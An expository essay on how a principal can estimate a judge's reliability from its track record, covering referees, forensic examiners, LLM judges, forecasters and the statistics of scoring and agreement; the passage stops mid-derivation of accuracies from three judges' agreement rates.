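# Estimating a judge's reliability from its track record

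## What a principal needs to know about a judge

People often have to act on verdicts they cannot check. A court accepts a fingerprint examiner's match, and a software company accepts one AI model's grades of another. The *principal* is whoever relies on the verdict, and the *judge* is the person or system that gives it. A principal who cannot check a new verdict can still look at the judge's *track record*, meaning its past verdicts and whatever anyone knows about which were right. It is hard to work out how much trust such a record supports.

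Journal editors regularly have to decide how far to trust their referees, and the proof of the Kepler conjecture was an extreme case. The conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In 1998 the mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that ran to 250 pages and relied on a huge amount of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to a dozen referees, where most journals use one to three. They worked on it for years before giving up, as *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) recounts. They had found no error, and Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led them, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was sound. Robert MacPherson, the editor in charge, could hardly check the proof better alone, so he had to decide how much to rely on their verdict.

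### From the record to the new verdict

Suppose an editor in this position knows how one referee did in the past: of 20 earlier verdicts, 18 turned out right. It seems natural to give the new verdict a 90% chance of being right. That conclusion takes three steps. The editor counts successes and gets a rate, assigns the rate to a class of cases, and then places the new paper in that class. Written out:

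1. Of this referee's 20 verdicts on record, 18 were right.
2. So about 90% of this referee's verdicts on geometry papers are right.
3. The new paper is a geometry paper.
4. So the verdict on the new paper is right with probability of about 0.9.

Lines 2 to 4 form a *statistical syllogism*, an argument from a proportion in a class to a single member of it. In *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, Franklin gives the example that nearly all flights land safely, so a given passenger's flight very probably will too. He applies the same reasoning to pundits, arguing that if the great majority of a pundit's earlier predictions proved false, nobody should believe the next one.

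The probability in the conclusion is relative to the evidence stated. If 90% of Texans are rich and Tex is a Texan, then on that evidence Tex is rich with probability 0.9. Franklin argues that the objection that Tex might be a philosopher does not refute this, because it brings in different evidence, which supports a different probability. Similarly, the editor's 0.9 no longer applies once the editor learns that the referee gave up halfway through the proof. But lines 2 and 3 on their own do support the conclusion, so any error in the inference comes before that step.

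Counting how often a judge was right requires *ground truth*, the correct answer to each past case, established independently of the judge. For the Kepler conjecture, a computer-checked proof supplied it, but the journal paper presenting that proof appeared only in 2017. Researchers who want to test judges cannot wait that long, so they usually construct cases whose answers they already know. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes studies in which forensic examiners are given pairs of samples and asked whether both came from the same source, which the researchers know and the examiners do not. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and counted how many of them AI reviewing systems caught. They left out novelty and significance, which generally lack a clear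 ground truth, though an editor may care more about those than about a wrong sign in an equation. Even a test that seems definitive may be fallible, so medical researchers increasingly write "reference standard" instead of "gold standard", according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*.

A track record may be too short to estimate a judge's reliability precisely. A judge who was right in 18 of 20 cases has a 90% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. The record may also be unrepresentative. An editor who rejects a paper on a referee's advice may never learn whether the advice was right, so the referee's record consists mostly of papers the editor accepted.

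The principal also needs to know which class of past cases the rate covers. An editor could attach the 90% to all of the referee's reports or only to those on geometry. Philosophers call this choice the problem of the *reference class* (the set of past cases over which one counts the rate). Too broad a class can mislead badly. Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewing system, Skepthical, caught 70.6% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. It caught 82.2% of general faults, such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper, but only 46.7% of misrepresented citations. An editor worried about citations would be wrong to rely on the 70.6%. The same problem arises when the class is a group of people. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a test of 173 examiners in which the overall false-positive rate for bullets was 0.656%. But 80% of the examiners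 made no errors on bullets, and a small number made most of the errors, so the overall rate probably overstates how often the typical examiner errs and greatly understates it for a few.

Placing the new case in the class is perhaps the step that principals notice least. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. To expect the same of a real submission, an editor must assume that its errors resemble the planted ones. Litvak says plainly that nobody knows whether they do, or which errors are common in published papers. There is a further reason for caution: Litvak's first batch of errors was so easy that the systems quickly reached the top of the scale, and he then made harder ones. The figure of 71 therefore depends partly on how hard he chose to make the test. (Whether error rates hold up when the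 cases change is a large question of its own.)

The principal's ignorance makes this worse. In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted something a reader needed, so the success rate is lower for papers whose main fault is an omission. But to apply that lower rate, an editor would have to know that the paper had such a fault, and an editor who knew that would not need the reviewer.

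### Reliability and consistency

*Reliability* is the probability that the judge's verdict is right on a case of a stated kind. *Consistency* is giving the same verdict again on the same case. A judge can be consistent without being reliable. For example, a judge who compares essays in pairs and always prefers the one on top will give identical verdicts when handed the same pile in the same order. If the better essay is on top half the time, half of those verdicts will be wrong.

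An *LLM judge* is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that someone uses to grade or compare answers, usually those of other models. People use LLM judges because expert human evaluation is slow and expensive, as *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) notes. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes two uses, evaluating text that a model wrote and annotating text that no model wrote, for instance to create a dataset. According to *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), developers use the judges' verdicts to estimate how often a model breaks safety rules, and those estimates feed into decisions about releasing it. LLM judges also help to test other judges. Zubeldia and colleagues had a panel of three models decide whether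 each review had caught a planted error, but checked the panel against a human on only one paper.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges. One of them, the small model Qwen 3 8B, agreed with itself almost perfectly over repeated runs, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect. Yet when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, the answer in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, where an even-handed judge would give 50%. On a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers it chose correctly in 64.5% of cases, not far above coin-tossing. This is no law about LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, showed almost no preference for either position and chose correctly in 95.6% of cases. (The word "reliability" in the title of the study means consistency, a common usage in this literature and an easy one to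 trip over.)

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap in another small, now old model, LLaMA-3-8B. The model scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and gave 97.3% of them the same score every time. Its scores averaged 23 points higher than those of nine human raters and correlated only weakly with them (0.275). The raters agreed very closely with one another, so noise in their ratings is an unlikely explanation, though their agreement doesn't prove that their ratings were correct.

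Human experts are less consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of prints they had compared seven months before, without telling them so. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions. When they had wrongly ruled out a match the first time, they repeated the mistake 30% of the time. Asking twice would therefore have exposed most of those errors, because the two answers would have differed.

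Inconsistency puts an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. If a judge answers a set of yes-or-no cases twice and contradicts itself on a share *d* of them, one of its two answers is wrong in each of those cases, so its error rate over both rounds is at least *d*/2. A judge that flips on 20% of cases can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. A perfectly consistent judge could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

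### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A single success rate omits information the principal needs, even when ground truth is plentiful. Collot and colleagues give real counts for Judge A, an LLM judge used to flag responses that broke safety rules. Of 1,000 responses, 83 were violations.

| | Violation (83) | No violation (917) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags it | 63 | 133 |
| Judge A passes it | 20 | 784 |

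*Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that the judge calls positive, here 63/83, or 76%. *Specificity* is the share of true negatives that it calls negative, 784/917, or 85%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are in fact positive, 8.3%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the three:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

With so few violations, specificity carries almost 92% of the weight. Compare Judge A with a second judge from the same test, and with an imaginary one that never flags anything:

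| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 85% | 84.7% |
| Judge B | 57% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 91.7% |

The useless judge has the highest accuracy. Of the two real judges, B is more accurate, but only because violations are rare. If each judge's two error rates stayed the same and violations made up more than about 27% of the cases, A would be more accurate.

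Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Choosing B over A avoids 64 false alarms but lets through 16 more violations, so A is better if one missed violation does more harm than four false alarms. Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 81% for A and 75% for B. They recommend it for comparing how often different models misbehave, because the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. A real gap of 10 percentage points shows up as about 6 with Judge A and about 5 with Judge B. The argument is sound for that purpose, but in this set of cases balanced accuracy treats one missed violation as equal to 11 false alarms, and a principal who weighs the two errors differently needs both rates.

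Many studies of judges measure only how many errors the judges catch. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, received papers with nine major errors inserted. On average they spotted between 2.58 and 3 of the nine, a sensitivity of around 30%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a similar range, a quarter to a third, for controlled trials of human peer review. These figures give an editor reason to doubt a report that finds nothing wrong, but they don't show how often reviewers object to things that are fine. Litvak did not measure false alarms either, and a system that objected to every sentence would score well on a count of errors caught. His best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and his worst made 125.

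A principal also needs to know how each error rate is defined. Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" below 10% for most of their systems, meaning the share of a system's flags on unaltered papers that were clearly false. Elsewhere the phrase usually means 1 − specificity, the share of negative cases that the judge flags. For Judge A, 68% of flags are false (133/196), while 1 − specificity is 14.5% (133/917).

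Some judges give probabilities instead of yes or no, as Fejes Tóth did. Such a judge should be *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies. For example, 99% of the proofs that a calibrated referee calls 99% certain are sound. A single such statement cannot be checked, and it would take several hundred to distinguish a referee who is right 99% of the time from one who is right 97% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. A judge who gave every response in the safety test an 8.3% chance of being a violation would be perfectly calibrated on that test but would not help find the violations.

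### Five views

People who study or rely on judges disagree about how a principal should infer a judge's reliability, and five views are common. Some would test the judge on cases with known answers and trust it according to its score. Others would infer which judges are reliable from the pattern of agreement among them. A third group argues that a success rate has no definite bearing on a new case until the principal has chosen a reference class. A fourth wants to know how the judge reaches its verdicts before applying its record to anything new. A fifth asks first what the judge gains by looking reliable, because a judge can earn a good record without knowing much.

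## The view that a judge should be trusted by its score on known answers

Testing a judge on known answers doesn't require understanding how the judge thinks, so the same method works for a fingerprint examiner and a language model. Credentials and confidence are harder to interpret, because only scoring judges can show whether the credentialed or confident ones are right more often.

People who hold this view claim that a test measures a judge's reliability with a margin of error anyone can calculate. This claim is mathematical. They also claim that judges who score well now mostly continue to score well, and a good deal of evidence supports this, most of it from forecasting.

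### Estimating a success rate

Suppose a judge gets 45 of 50 test cases right. The raw rate is 90%, but a judge with a true reliability of 85% could easily have scored 45 by luck. Bayesian estimation accounts for this by treating the reliability, *p*, as unknown. The principal starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*, and updates it on the score. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

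If each verdict is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of any particular sequence of 45 right and 5 wrong verdicts is p⁴⁵(1 − p)⁵. Under a uniform prior, the distribution after the test is proportional to that expression, and the principal's estimate is its mean:

∫ p⁴⁶(1 − p)⁵ dp ÷ ∫ p⁴⁵(1 − p)⁵ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Over that range ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the ratio is

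(46! 5! / 52!) ÷ (45! 5! / 51!) = 46/52 ≈ 88%

If a judge gets *k* verdicts right out of *n*, its estimated reliability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if it had judged two more cases and got one right. This is also the probability that its next verdict on a case of the same kind will be right. The editor's referee got 18 right out of 20, so the estimate is 19/22, or about 86%, a little less than the intuitive estimate of 18/20, or 90%.

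The same distribution gives an interval for the judge's accuracy. After 45 right answers out of 50, 95% of the probability lies between 79% and 96%, so the principal can be fairly sure that this judge is better than 75% but cannot distinguish it from a judge who is right 94% of the time. Ten times as much testing makes the interval about a third as wide, so with 450 right out of 500 it runs from 87% to 92%.

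A principal usually has information that the uniform prior leaves out. For example, an editor might know from experience that referees are right about 70% of the time, and count that experience as 20 cases, 14 right and 6 wrong. The estimate then becomes (45 + 14)/(50 + 20), or 84%. Critics of Bayesian methods dislike that someone with a different prior would get a different number, but the difference shrinks as the record grows.

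### Rare errors need many tests

A judge that makes no errors on a test may still make some on other cases. If its error rate is *e*, the probability that it judges *n* independent cases without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free test of 300 cases therefore rules out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A single mistake among the 300 would raise that bound to nearly 1.6%. With no mistakes, the bound is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

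The firearms examiners had an overall false-positive rate of 0.656% on bullets. An examiner with exactly that error rate would still have about a one in seven chance of a perfect score on 300 such comparisons.

This matters most where one error does great harm. An AI judge can work through 30,000 cases quickly, which no human examiner will do, but somebody still has to supply 30,000 correct answers. The cases must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of ten cases are closer to ten cases than to 300.

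### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters give probabilities rather than verdicts that can be counted as right or wrong, so their accuracy is usually measured with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, define it as the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in something that did not happen.

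Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a treaty will be signed by June. If it is, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it isn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Giving 50% to each outcome always scores 0.5. (Some authors count only one of the two outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which halves all these numbers.)

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier scores by misstating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.42. If they say 90% to look decisive, they expect a worse score of 0.50. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*. It rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones, so a forecaster who always states the base rate gets only a mediocre score.

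### Skill, luck and difficulty

Any score is partly luck. Psychologists who design tests write this as

X = T + E

where *X* is the observed score, *T* the person's true level and *E* an error that averages zero. The people at the top of a ranking tend to have both high skill and good luck. Their skill carries over to the next test and their luck does not, so on average they score closer to the middle next time. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens even if nobody's skill has changed.

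The correlation *r* between two comparable tests tells the principal how much regression to expect. If the luck in one test is independent of the luck in the other, *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill, and the best guess for a judge's next score is

average + r × (score − average)

The editor with a prior of 70% did much the same thing, moving a high score part of the way back towards what is normal for referees.

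Luck matters more in short records. In the spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus, two entrants had average scores that would have put them in the top five, but one had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and the other 137. Partly for this reason, Metaculus ranks entrants by total score instead of average, and the two finished 41st and 21st.

Difficulty is a separate problem. A forecaster who picks easy questions can have a better average than a more skilled one who picks hard ones, and a referee who happens to receive simple papers has the same advantage. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the people together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a person with skill *θ* answers a question correctly is

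P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is its *discrimination* (how sharply it separates people whose skill is near *b*), and e is about 2.718. By convention, the average person has *θ* = 0, and one unit is one standard deviation. With *a* = 1, someone with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly on a question of average difficulty (*b* = 0) and a 27% chance on one with *b* = 2. On a question with *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, an average person has a 50% chance and someone with *θ* = 1 has an 88% chance. If *a* is 0.5, those chances are 50% and 62%, so the tester learns much less from the answer about who is better.

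The method needs several judges who have answered overlapping sets of questions, because nobody can tell from a single judge's record whether a high score reflects skill or easy questions.

### Does measured skill persist?

The best-known evidence that past accuracy predicts later accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics, and the project called the most accurate 2% *superforecasters*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites two figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Across all forecasters, performance in one year correlated with performance in the next at 0.65, and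 roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Forecasters also differed widely in skill. According to AI Impacts, the best superforecaster in the second year had a Brier score of 0.14, where lower is better, while giving even odds to every outcome would have scored 0.53.

A correlation of 0.65 still implies a good deal of regression. A forecaster two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 better in the next. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year should be in the top 2% again the next, far below the 70% seen among superforecasters. The gap may be partly because superforecasters did not have to finish in the top 2% again to keep their status, but the project had also put them together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic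 Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row. It attributes this partly to ability and partly to motivation and "enriched environments", and concludes that superforecasters are ["partly discovered and partly created"]. The 0.65 correlation is therefore a better guide than the 70% figure to what a good judge will do if left alone.

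*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also reports a lasting gap, this one between the top and bottom 500 forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open. This is weaker evidence, because the ranking and the yearly scores seem to be based on the same forecasts. If so, some gap in most years was inevitable.

Himmelstein and colleagues ran a more careful test, using two seasons of a later IARPA tournament. Before forecasting began, participants took tests of reasoning and numeracy, questionnaires on thinking style and a quiz on current affairs. This let the researchers measure how well these traits predicted accuracy, and how soon a forecaster's track record became a better predictor.

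| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average questions per forecaster | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between first-half and second-half scores | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Differences in accuracy explained by traits and demographics | 14% | 11% |
| The same, with past performance added | 57% (after 80 questions) | 53% (after 200 questions) |

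The ranges in the fourth row come from three ways of scoring. The first averaged each forecaster's accuracy relative to others on the same question. The second also adjusted for timing, since a forecast made the day before an election is easier than one made three months before. The third used a version of item response theory that also adjusts for timing. The last row uses the third method, which did best there. The simple averages explained only 34% in the first season and 41% in the second.

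In both seasons, past performance became the stronger predictor once about 20 questions had resolved. But "performance" here includes how active people were. In the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made was more informative than their accuracy until more than 40 questions had resolved. In the second season, where everyone had to make at least five forecasts per session, accuracy was the best predictor as soon as it was available. These counts also include every question that had resolved in the tournament, and many forecasters had answered only some of them, so 20 questions is not a general rule for how long a record should be.

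The half-to-half correlations are much lower than 0.65 in the first season, probably in large part because the records are short. In test theory, if a test has reliability *r*, one *m* times as long should have reliability mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). Starting from 0.36, a record four times as long should have reliability 0.69. The second season's records were about four times as long, and the correlations were 0.54 to 0.66, although the forecasters and questions also differed.

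The researchers then predicted accuracy on questions they had kept out of the analysis. Traits alone correlated with that accuracy at 0.22 in the first season and 0.21 in the second, while past accuracy, scored with item response theory, correlated at 0.41 and 0.55. This is fairly strong support for scoring judges, though well short of certainty about any one of them. The practical gain from better scoring was small. In the first season, giving better forecasters more weight in the combined forecast lowered its Brier score from 0.271 to 0.251 with the simplest measure of past accuracy and to 0.238 with the most elaborate. Weights based on traits alone gave 0.239. In the second season, all the methods based on past accuracy did about equally well.

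Traits are most useful when a judge has no record. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes tests meant to predict forecasting skill in less time by basing each question on the person's earlier answers. These tests still score people on known answers, but they use puzzles instead of forecasts.

### Cooke's seed questions

Some experts make judgments that can't be checked for decades, such as the chance that a dam will fail. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to score these experts. Along with the questions of interest, an analyst asks them *seed questions* from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of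 exceeding.

The analyst then checks where the true values fell. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the range, nine between the low end and the median, nine between the median and the high end, and one above the range. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as this expert did. Experts whose ranges are far too narrow, a common fault, score close to zero. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since a calibrated expert could still give ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may give no weight to experts below a calibration threshold.

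A method that picks the experts who did best on the seeds will look good on those seeds. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the seeds in each of 33 studies and tested the combined judgment on the other 20%, over all such splits. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 when tested on the same seeds used to set the weights, so some of its apparent advantage was luck. On the held-out seeds, its calibration was somewhat worse than equal weighting's, and it won because its ranges were much narrower. A principal who cares mainly about not being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

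Himmelstein and colleagues tried a rough version of Cooke's method, comparing forecasters' confidence on the current-affairs quiz with their results. Overconfidence correlated with accuracy at only about −0.15. This is little evidence against the method, because they call the attempt narrow and the quiz was a poor test. Whether seed questions reveal anything about long-range forecasts is a separate question.

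### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting also shows the uses and limits of scoring AI judges. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans on short-range questions.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck in the selection does not inflate their results. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score against the professionals was −20.03, where zero means equal performance. In spring 2026 it was −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 result differs significantly from zero. That doesn't prove the teams are equal, but the spring interval rules out a gap anywhere near as large as the one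 a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an earlier round in which superforecasters still beat the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with systems that answered later questions. It planned a new human round for the fall.

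Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this old baseline and to having the superforecasters work largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because the score measures people under conditions in which no client would use them.

AI systems may also score well by copying. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters can see the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the benchmark's 527 forecasters and found that none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, demonstrably beat the price after he allowed for the number of tests. A good score on these questions therefore cannot distinguish a skilled forecaster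 from one who repeats the market price. It may be a good reason to trust a forecast when there is a market to copy, but not when there isn't.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He considers it still open whether AI does as well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, because AI systems did significantly worse on them in a test about a year earlier.

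### When only some verdicts get checked

Tournament questions resolve regardless of what anyone predicted, but many judges' verdicts determine whether the correct answer can be observed. A court that releases a defendant on bail later learns whether the defendant returned for trial, but if it jails the defendant, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The court's track record therefore shows its errors of leniency but not its errors of severity. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this *The Selective Labels Problem*.

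A long track record can be uninformative if the correct answers are known for only some of the decisions. Suppose a bail judge decides 1,000 cases, releasing 700 defendants and jailing 300, and 70 of those released fail to return. The judge was right about 630 of the 700, or 90%, but we can't observe whether the jailed defendants would have returned. If none of them would have, the judge was right in 930 of the 1,000 cases. If all of them would have, the judge was right in only 630. Without further assumptions, we can conclude only that the judge's accuracy is between 63% and 93%, and more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

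One way to narrow them is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. This works only if the judge had no other information. If the judge jailed people partly because of something that happened in the courtroom and was not recorded, the two groups differ in ways the data do not show, and the estimate is biased.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose *contraction*, a method that uses differences in judges' leniency to test whether an algorithm would choose better than they do. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another 70%, and that the court assigns cases more or less at random, so that the two see similar people. The researcher takes the defendants whom the lenient judge released, lets the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until only 70% of the original caseload remains free, and counts how many of those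 failed to return to court. These outcomes are all on record because the lenient judge released all these people. If the strict judge's released defendants failed to return more often, that judge chose whom to jail less well than the algorithm did.

This gives a comparison at equal severity rather than an accuracy rate, and it still doesn't show how the people jailed by even the lenient judge would have behaved if released. It also requires several judges with similar caseloads, so an editor with one trusted referee cannot use it.

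The most dependable remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that would normally go unchecked. If the court in the example released 30 of the 300 at random and 12 failed to return, the best estimate for all 300 would be 120, and the judge's accuracy would be about 75%, with a 95% interval from roughly 70% to 81%. The 30 extra outcomes would have narrowed the range from 30 percentage points to 11. Courts are unlikely to release people they consider dangerous just to measure a judge's accuracy. But a developer who uses an LLM judge to block harmful responses can have people review a random sample of both the blocked and the allowed responses, though this takes reviewers' time.

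## The view that agreement among judges reveals who is reliable

Sometimes a principal has no correct answers, even for a sample of cases. Courts rarely learn for certain whether a convicted defendant committed the crime, and a company that has five language models grade the politeness of thousands of replies may have no accepted grade for any reply. The principal then can't score the judges, but may still have several judges' verdicts on the same cases.

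Some people think the judges' verdicts alone can show who is reliable. Accurate judges tend to agree with one another because they tend to give the right answer, while a judge who guesses agrees with the others only by chance. Estimating accuracy from this pattern of agreement requires assuming that the judges mostly do better than chance and that they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Critics mostly dispute these assumptions, since the rest of the argument is mathematical.

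### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 asked how likely a majority vote is to be right. His theorem concerns voters choosing between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same *competence* (the probability of picking the correct option), that this probability is greater than one half, and that the votes are independent. Modern versions usually take independence to mean *conditional independence*, which holds when, given which option is correct, one voter's error doesn't change the probability of another's.

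If competence is *p* and the number of voters *n* is odd, then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ

where the sum runs over every number of right votes *h* greater than n/2, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose *h* voters out of *n*. With three voters at 0.7, either all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such voters it is right 90% of the time. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches 1.

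*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that more voters help. Suppose two voters join an odd-sized panel. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. They reverse a wrong majority if both are right, and a right majority if both are wrong. The first event is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, where p is each voter's competence, the probability of being right. At a competence of 0.7, new voters correct a wrong majority 7 times for every 3 times they overturn a right one. If competence is below one half, they do more harm than good. For example, nine voters at 0.4 produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

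A crowd of any size can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never speak to one another can still make correlated errors, because they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. For example, a lying witness may mislead the whole jury.

Jurors' errors may well be independent if we also hold such common causes fixed, for example by considering only trials in which a convincing witness lied. But in those trials the jurors will probably be wrong more often than right, so the premise about competence fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realistic cases almost never justify both premises at once. This is a serious objection to the theorem's claim about the limit, but a weaker one to the modest claim that nine judges usually do better than one.

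### Weights for unequal judges

Judges usually differ in competence, and a principal who knows by how much should not count their votes equally. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start. By Bayes' theorem, a vote from a judge with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of that judge's answer by p/(1 − p). If the judges are conditionally independent, the principal can multiply these factors together, or equivalently add their logarithms. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each judge has the weight

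w = log(p/(1 − p))

Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, in *Beyond Condorcet*, credit this result to work from the early 1980s. With natural logarithms, the weights are as follows.

| Accuracy | Factor on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

A judge who guesses gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets negative weight, because the principal can learn by believing the opposite of what that judge says.

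If the judges with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 both disagree with the one at 0.9, their combined weight is 2.23 against 2.20, and their answer has a 51% chance of being right. Any two of these judges outweigh the third, so the best rule for this panel is an ordinary majority vote. It is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best judge alone. If the weakest judge's accuracy were 0.69, the principal should follow the best judge and ignore the other two.

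So the two weaker judges hardly improve the verdicts, but they let a principal who doesn't know anyone's accuracy work out how accurate the best judge is.

### From agreement to accuracy

Take two judges who answer yes-or-no cases, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, and suppose that whether one is right on a case is independent of whether the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

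a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2p₁p₂

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 1 − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 4p₁p₂, which factorises:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each bracket measures how far a judge is from guessing, and is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. If either judge guesses, the right-hand side is zero, so the two agree half the time however good the other is.

The agreement rate between two judges is not enough to find either one's accuracy, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. A rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 1 and 0.74, or 0.846 for both. A third judge adds one unknown and two equations, making three of each.

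Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Write x for 2p − 1. Then

x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.32, x₂x₃ = 0.24

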